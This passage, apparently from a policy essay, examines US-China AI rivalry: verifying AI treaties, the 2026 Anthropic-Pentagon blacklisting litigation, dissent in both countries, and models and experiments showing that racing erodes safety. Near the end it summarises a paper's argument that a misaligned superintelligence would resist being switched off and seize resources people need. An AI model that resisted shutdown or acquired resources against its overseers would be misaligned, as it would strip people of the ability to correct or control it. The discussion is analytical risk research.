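During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union came to accept some spying as useful. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let each side check the other's compliance by "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what the other needed to observe to verify compliance.

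Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have agreed to limit its weapons if the other could secretly build more. Satellites made it likely that each side would detect large violations in time to respond, so the two could sign agreements without trusting each other. Satellites could also reassure a government that was overestimating its rival, as American satellites had done when they showed that the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead, did not exist.

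Some researchers want to apply this to AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would again forbid interference with national technical means. Countries would gather their AI chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could confirm what the chips were doing or that they were switched off. According to the paper, large data centres should be easy to check because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are.

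Small or hidden facilities are harder to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes searching for them using satellite and infrared images, documents from data centre suppliers, news reports and social media posts, then inspecting suspicious sites. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do now, to check for secret rooms full of chips.

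Viewed this way, the American order to collect intelligence on foreign AI projects could help verify a future agreement as well as help the United States compete. The same agency could report that China was keeping its promises or that China was about to overtake the United States. An agreement would require each government to accept being watched by the other, and neither has offered to.

The main objection is that observers would learn more than whether the rules are being followed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspecting a data centre on a military base could leak sensitive information, and suggests keeping AI data centres away from such bases. That would protect military secrets but not commercial ones. An inspector who could see how a company trains its models might learn more than a distiller does from millions of the models'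 answers. A list of every large data centre would also help anyone planning an attack.

How much inspectors need to see depends on the agreement. They can confirm that chips are switched off without learning anything about a company's methods. To check that a company was developing AI more slowly, as Amodei wants, they would need to know what it was training and how quickly its methods were improving, and satellite images would not reveal either. A complete halt would therefore be easier to verify than a slowdown, although governments are much less likely to agree to one.

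## Dissent in the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments both face people at home who object to their AI plans. Objectors can criticise a policy, refuse to supply the government, or organise others against it. In 2026 Anthropic did the first two when it refused to let the American military use its models for two purposes and said so publicly. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government punished the company for its refusal or for its public statements.

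### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Neither side disputes this history, which Judge Rita Lin sets out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

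In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's position can be defended on democratic grounds, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove a company's chief executive. Commanders also need to know in advance what their tools will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that stays in a critical military system while keeping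 control over lawful uses of it.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

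Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. A day later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

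Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it wanted to approve operational decisions, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. The first claim failed in court because Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued that the company might tamper with a future version.

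The second claim had more support. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to the two bans. If accurate, this would worry commanders. But an offer to consider exceptions is less intrusive than a flat ban, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

### Two laws and two rulings

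The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
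| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | 27 August: for Anthropic, with a permanent injunction | 25 September: for the government, by two votes to one |

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic's training of restrictions into its models counts as manipulating them, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that under the ruling a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that, under the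 majority's reading, might count as a risk simply because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

Both courts can be right about the laws, which are worded differently, but their findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin relied on the timing, the insults in the two announcements, and Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's public statements among the reasons the risk it posed had grown. The appeals court replied that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI.

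The courts may have reached different conclusions partly because they were judging different penalties. The appeals court considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a contract dispute could explain. Lin also had to consider Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with contractors. A disagreement over two military uses does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude.

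Contractors must still keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

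The rest of the government has not treated Anthropic as a saboteur. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had ordered the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, said the company was "back on the right side" (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*). Michael posted the next day that the company was still a designated risk. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, the Federal Communications Commission placed orders for Claude in May and July, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model.

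### China's place in the dispute

When Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties, they accused Anthropic of arrogance, left-wing ideology and endangering troops, and neither mentioned China. But Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, which required "any lawful use" terms in all Pentagon AI contracts, described military AI as a race and treated moving too slowly as a bigger danger than imperfectly controlled AI.

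An actual war probably mattered more. The Pentagon was using its Maven system, which ran partly on Claude, to help choose targets in Iran that February. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during an active conflict. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

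Anthropic's supporters have argued more openly than the Pentagon has that the United States could fall behind China. In October, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that its ruling could cause the government to lose access to advanced AI while it competes with China, as MeriTalk reports in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They have a point, since Hegseth dropped a product he had just called exquisite. But this argument can help Anthropic only because Claude is so good. A company with a mediocre model couldn't claim that the government needs it, though it would have the same right to criticise the government.

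### Accusing critics of helping China

Trump brought up China when he responded to Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development. According to Asianet Newsable, he posted that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He was claiming that China benefits from the opposition, not that China had organised it, though a reader could easily infer that too.

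Americans have ordinary reasons to oppose data centres, including electricity bills, water use and noise. Data Center Watch, a research project, had counted 142 activist groups in 24 states by early 2025, before the issue became prominent in national politics. If these groups block enough projects, American companies will have less computing power, which may benefit China. Opposing a power station or a tax cut for chipmakers could benefit China in the same way, but nobody would normally call that opposition a conspiracy.

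Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a moratorium on new data centres, drew criticism for appearing with Chinese scientists to discuss the dangers of AI. His critics' one reasonable concern was that scientists who work in China cannot freely contradict their government, so an American audience should not treat them as independent sources on Chinese policy. But the scientists' warnings about AI are scientific claims that others can check, and many Western researchers make the same claims.

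China has tried to stir up local opposition to an American industrial project before. In 2022 the security company Mandiant described Dragonbridge, a network of fake accounts that promoted China's interests. Some of the accounts posed as Texans worried about pollution from a planned rare-earth processing plant, which would have competed with China's near-monopoly. Mandiant found that the posts attracted little attention from real people.

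That campaign makes it plausible that someone would try a similar one against data centres. It does not show that the opponents of the Texas plant were insincere, or that the campaign persuaded anyone. To show that China is behind the opposition to data centres, an investigator would need to trace accounts or money to China and show that the movement would be weaker without them.

### The China Initiative

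Scientists of Chinese descent have faced more suspicion than dissenters, though most of them had not expressed any dissent. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors soon also charged academics with deliberately failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding to the American agencies that paid for their research.

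By late 2021, *MIT Technology Review* had counted 77 cases and 148 defendants, about 130 of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, but that share somewhat understates their success because many cases were still open and some defendants were out of reach in China.

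The outcomes varied widely. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aviation technology, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury failed to agree, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after arresting him. The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said it had created a harmful impression of bias, but he had found no prosecutor acting out of prejudice.

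Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages are probably too high for the whole group. The researchers also found that more scientists of Chinese descent left the United States after 2018, but the pandemic and better-paid jobs in China could account for some of this increase.

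These losses harm a country that believes it is racing China in AI. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that people who took their first degree in China made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those who took it in the United States. Qian's figures on talent suggest that most have stayed. Xu's case and Linwei Ding's later theft of Google's files show that the programme was addressing a real problem, but it did so badly by treating undeclared links to China as a sign of spying.

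### Pressure on Chinese entrepreneurs and researchers

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, told an audience in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation. Ten days later the authorities halted a share sale that was expected to raise about $37 billion for his finance company, Ant Group. Ma then disappeared from public view for nearly three months. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion.

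Regulators had good reasons to worry about Ant, which arranged enormous numbers of loans while keeping only about 2% of them on its own books. As with Anthropic, the government had both a defensible concern and a public insult to respond to, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered. But Anthropic sued within ten days and won a first injunction within a month, whereas Ma did not challenge the government in court or in the press, and other entrepreneurs learned to keep quiet.

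Competition with the United States has since made Beijing friendlier to entrepreneurs, because officials who want Chinese companies to catch up in AI have less reason to intimidate their founders. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng to a meeting with business leaders, weeks after DeepSeek released R1.

Competition with the United States has also made the Chinese government more possessive of its AI experts. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the travelers might reveal secrets or be detained by Washington as a bargaining chip. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the travel limits seem to be informal, so the number of people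 affected is unclear. The limits also apply to people the government values, not to known critics.

### What Chinese scientists may say about AI risk

Chinese scientists openly debate the dangers of AI, and some support stricter limits than most American officials would. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In March 2024, the prominent computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and agreed on "red lines", including that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

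These scientists are not dissidents. Yao is one of the most honoured academics in China, and Zeng has advised the government. Their warnings fit the government's official calls for human control of AI and for global rules. They may still be sincere, and might say the same things in a freer country. But because their warnings fit official policy, their freedom to discuss extinction does little to show what else they could discuss.

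Criticism of the state's own use of technology is riskier. In 2024 Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared a proposed national internet ID to a surveillance device attached to every person online. Her post soon disappeared from the social network Weibo. Rules on generative AI also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese user cannot rely on one for an honest account of such disputes.

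Organised opposition is even more restricted. In 2019 programmers used the code-sharing site GitHub to protest against working from nine to nine, six days a week. Several Chinese companies' web browsers blocked the page. The protest did not criticise the Communist Party, but it showed that tech workers could organise across companies. Nothing in China resembles the American AI employees' letter on pacing.

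In China, refusal to supply the state is the hardest form of dissent to observe. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support national intelligence work. Outsiders would probably never hear of a company quietly turning down a military contract, so the lack of a known Chinese equivalent to Anthropic's refusal does not prove that no company has tried.

### Courts, press and elections

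| | United States | China | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | A company can sue a cabinet member and sometimes win | People can sue companies and some agencies, but courts answer to the Party | Small firms may not be able to afford a lawsuit or survive until it ends |
| Press | Reporters published both sides' positions during the Pentagon talks | Media and platforms remove criticism of the leadership | Chinese media do discuss job losses, fraud and privacy |
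| Elections | Voters can replace the officials who set AI policy | No competitive national elections | AI companies spend heavily on American campaigns |

People who object to AI can sometimes win in Chinese courts. In 2020 a court in Hangzhou ordered a safari park to delete the facial data it had collected from Guo Bing, a law professor who had sued over its use of facial recognition at the gates. The defendant was a business, however, and a similar judgment against the police seems very unlikely.

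The docket of Anthropic's case in Washington shows the contrast. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists about fifteen outside briefs supporting the company in April 2026, and one supporting the government. The company's supporters included employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, technology trade associations and Catholic theologians, who all opposed the Pentagon under their own names during a war.

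Others were more cautious. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members feared similar treatment, and more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. A legal victory six months later does not reassure a supplier that has already decided to keep its opinions to itself, and that kind of silence leaves no record in either the United States or China.

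### Must democracies win because they tolerate dissent?

Anthropic and others say democracies need to lead in AI because authoritarian governments would use it for repression. A more practical claim is that democracies will do better because critics can point out their mistakes.

The practical claim has mixed support. Public criticism and failed prosecutions helped end the China Initiative after a little over three years, which is the kind of correction the claim's supporters have in mind. But China's limits on speech, which prevent engineers from arguing about surveillance but not about model architecture, did not stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from coming within months of the frontier.

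The moral claim depends on democracies staying tolerant while they race. In the United States, thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against the company's work on Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2019 the country's top general said that Google's work in China was indirectly helping the Chinese army, and the investor Peter Thiel called the company's behaviour "seemingly treasonous". Trump was president then too, yet the government did not blacklist Google. Eight years after the protests, the government tried to stop all federal agencies and military contractors from doing business with a company that had refused to allow two uses of its technology.

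Race thinking is one of several differences between 2018 and 2026. In 2018 the Pentagon hardly depended on AI, but by 2026 Claude was part of its classified systems during a war, so a supplier's refusal mattered much more. Hegseth was also unusually combative. Still, officials will be less willing to accept a supplier's refusal if they think AI is more important, and believing they are in a race for survival has the same effect.

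Anthropic refused to let the U.S. government use its AI for two purposes. One of them, mass surveillance of Americans, is the kind of repression Anthropic wants democracies to prevent. The Pentagon answered that the law already limits surveillance and that elected leaders should decide the rest. That answer is defensible as long as people can challenge those leaders without losing their business, and Lin's ruling protects people who do so better than the Washington ruling does.

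## What models and experiments show about racing

Critics of the race frame often claim that people who believe they are in a race take bigger risks. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fits that claim, but nobody can know what Hegseth would have done without the race. Researchers have therefore studied races using mathematical models, games played by paid volunteers, and experiments that give members of the public different accounts of the rivalry with China.

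### A model of teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. When µ is large, capability matters much more than anything a team can gain by reducing precautions.

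If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI succeeds | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI succeeds | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0, for every team |

The letter e stands for enmity. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bessent's warning that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won amounts to an enmity of 1.

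Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth about 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

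Both teams end up worse off than if neither had cut safety. With complete safety, each would have had an even chance of a payoff of 1, or 0.5 on average. Now half of each team's wins end in disaster, so its average payoff is 0.25.

In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if the result is 1 or more. With five teams instead of two, the safety level falls to 0.2. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by as much as it does with two teams, but the team would have won only a fifth of the time without the cut, so it less often gives up safety in a race it would have won anyway. Lower enmity raises the safety level because losing matters less to each team.

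Information can also make the race more dangerous. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak takes fewer precautions to give itself a chance of winning. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity. If the leader took more precautions, the second team would gain by dropping its own and overtaking. Close races are therefore the most dangerous. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead causes a disaster 80% of the time, and a leader that is 0.8 ahead does so 20% of the time. Knowing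 everyone's capability is still sometimes safer than knowing only one's own, as the rows with lower enmity show.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that cutting corners on safety saves a lot of time. If µ were 2 instead of 1 in the first example, both teams would choose complete safety. Scott Alexander estimates that proposed safety rules would delay American developers by only days, which suggests that µ is high for those rules. It may be much lower for harder problems, such as ensuring that a very capable system has the goals its developers intended.

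The model also assumes that the first AI built determines the outcome, that each team knows exactly how much danger it is accepting, and that teams make no agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could avoid cutting safety by building trust, merging or agreeing on common aims. A team that underestimated the danger would presumably cut safety further than the model predicts.

The enmity in the model need not be justified. If a speech convinces officials that losing would be a catastrophe, enmity (e) rises and they accept more risk, even if the speech is wrong. This is the clearest theoretical reason to think race talk is dangerous in itself, but it is deduced from the model's assumptions, not observed in officials.

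Hatz describes a later model, from 2022, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, that combines the mutual fear of an arms race with the uncertainty of a patent race. Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous in this model too. But here, investment in safety can increase the overall risk, because developers respond by deploying less mature systems sooner.

### Paying people to race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to a rival. It recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Many timed out or failed a comprehension test, which left 338 for the main analysis. Their average age was 28, and 44% were South African.

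Participants played in pairs, each running a company in a technological race. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, under these rules:

- A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half.
- Two Safe choices earned the players 1 point each, and two Unsafe choices 2 points each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
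- The game lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.
- Whoever had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied split the prize.
- A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, a player can gain a lot by taking a small risk. In a nine-round game against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe just once wins the race instead. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 points.

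From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other groups. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect their play. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its difference from the others was small to moderate, about a third of a standard deviation.

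Fernández Domingos and Han report that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. This result, which appears in the paper's title, comes from an exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns after the planned tests. In their most detailed calculation, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The effect is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the calculation leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113).

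In simpler versions of the calculation, leaders are instead slightly more likely than trailing players to choose Unsafe. The detailed version implies the same for players who had just chosen Unsafe, which was the more common choice. The claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore too strong.

The rival's previous move was a better predictor of a player's choice. In one calculation, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This could be retaliation or fear of losing ground, or some pairs may have been more reckless than others. A planned analysis that allowed for differences between pairs found a much weaker association, which fell just short of statistical significance.

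Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether having one makes people take more risks. To find out, researchers would need a group that played the same game alone, perhaps against a fixed target.

### What the evolutionary model adds

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and others start with either Safe or Unsafe and then repeat their rival's previous move.

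When players copy success reliably, the best strategy depends on the maximum risk. At 10%, it is to always choose Unsafe. At 60%, it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, it is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. The model could therefore explain how people who do not especially like risk end up playing Unsafe, since when one player starts with Unsafe, the other may copy that move.

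But the researchers chose these strategies after seeing how participants behaved, so the simulation cannot independently confirm the explanation. The simulation also fits the data best when copying is so unreliable that players who meet a strategy earning 40 points more than their own adopt it only about 60% of the time. Because none of the strategies depends directly on who is ahead, the model provides little evidence about the effects of falling behind.

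Governments might behave more carefully than these participants. The players could not talk to each other and had two minutes for each decision, whereas governments can negotiate, inspect and take advice for months. A setback in the game hurt only the winner, but an AI disaster could hurt everyone. But an official who thinks national survival is at stake may accept dangers that nobody would accept for £2. The experiment gives some reason to expect rivals to copy each other's recklessness, but hardly any basis for estimating how much governments would.

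### Telling people about a race with China

Survey experiments can more directly test the effect of calling AI development a race, by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same policy. Very few have done this for AI and China. No published experiment seems to have compared support for an AI safety rule when its description mentions the race and when it doesn't.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* comes closest. GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018. It told all those in this experiment that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article, which contained one of three messages:

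- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a senior national security official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase that risk, with a quote from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. They also said whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

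The call to stay ahead made little difference to either answer. Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. But even people who read no article had just heard about an arms race, so the experiment compares arguments about a race and doesn't test the race frame itself. This may also be why the call to stay ahead had so little effect.

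Most people also did not treat investment and cooperation as alternatives. Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05.

One experiment involved politicians, who matter more for policy than the public does. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email thousands of US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and some only described the think tank. Compared with the plain description, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. According to a summary on The Living Library, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

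Legislators in the study engaged as much with an ethical framing as with an economic one, so competition with China does not seem to have especially interested them. But the researchers measured engagement through clicks and attendance at an online event, and a legislator who clicks on a story about China may still vote for a strict AI law.

In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology, and varied which kind of country owned it. On average, respondents supported a competitor's technology less than a domestic one. But the averages and the statistical model gave opposite results on whether ownership by a friendly country increases support, so it is best to wait for the larger American and Chinese surveys they plan.

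In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of an online forum's chat group estimated the chances of cooperation between the United States and China. Those who first imagined being president during a crisis over a Chinese AI breakthrough put the chance of a mutual pause in development at 19%, compared with 13% for the others. The sample is too small to conclude much from, and the survey measured expectations rather than preferences.

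Ordinary polls show how much wording matters. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 Americans in which 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons. Support rose to 53% if another country was developing them, the largest shift towards racing in any of these studies. But the same people appear to have answered both questions, so they may have reacted to the difference between them. The headline also names China, while the question mentioned only another country.

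RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. In an April 2026 survey described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. People can want their country to lead and still put safety first, so politicians who ask only about leadership will think voters are more hawkish than they are.

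### The triple risk of racing to superintelligence

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country racing to superintelligence risks losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI it builds.

The risk of losing is a weak reason not to race on its own, because a country that stays out of a race can also end up behind. It becomes a stronger reason when combined with the claim that China is not yet racing to superintelligence but might start if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted, since the United States would then be creating the rival it fears.

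An AI race could lead to war partly because AI is harder to count than missiles. Two governments could each think they were ahead and be willing to fight, or one could attack first because it feared the other was about to gain a permanent advantage. Racing could also lead governments to let AI make faster military decisions, perhaps even about nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues accept that a preventive attack is unlikely for now, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

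They think loss of control could be the worst danger. Developers cannot yet reliably give AI the goals they intend. A superintelligence with other goals would have reason to resist being switched off and to acquire resources that people need. Racing would leave less time to solve this problem, encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. The least cautious developer might then decide the outcome for everyone.

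Rendall and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that racing makes developers less careful. They base this claim partly on the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, so their argument relies partly on that model's assumptions. Their proposal to share safety research is useful even if the assumptions are wrong, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. For a similar reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

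### A large lead, or several competitors

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control of AI was a reason to race. He thought the United States could use part of a "healthy lead" for safety when the most dangerous work began. Amodei's plan to slow down within the American lead rests on the same idea.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports Aschenbrenner, because in the model a leader that knows it is far ahead takes more precautions. But the model assigns capabilities to teams at random. A real country has to build its lead by spending more or holding its rival back, and the rival may respond by taking fewer precautions.

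Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the American government would use a lead for safety, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China neither attacks first nor refuses American terms. The objection about the government's priorities is the most practical, since a lead makes safety work possible but someone must still choose to do it.

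Another argument for competition is that a single dominant developer would be more dangerous. With several developers, customers can leave a careless one, researchers can compare AI systems and notice when one behaves strangely, and no single group controls the most powerful technology. If one company's AI went wrong, others might have systems that could help stop it. The model omits these benefits. In it, any successful AI counts as a good outcome, whatever the winner does with it, and rivals have no way to catch each other's mistakes.

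This defence of competition conflicts with Aschenbrenner's, because a lead large enough to allow plenty of time for safety is close to dominance. Somebody who wants both that lead and a limit on the leader's power would need the leader to accept checks from outsiders other than its competitors, such as inspectors or courts.

Whether several developers are safer than one depends largely on how bad the first serious failure is. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could pause training and other companies could learn from it. Competitors help if failures stay that limited, because they offer alternatives and expose mistakes. But if the first serious failure is irreversible, each additional developer makes it more likely.
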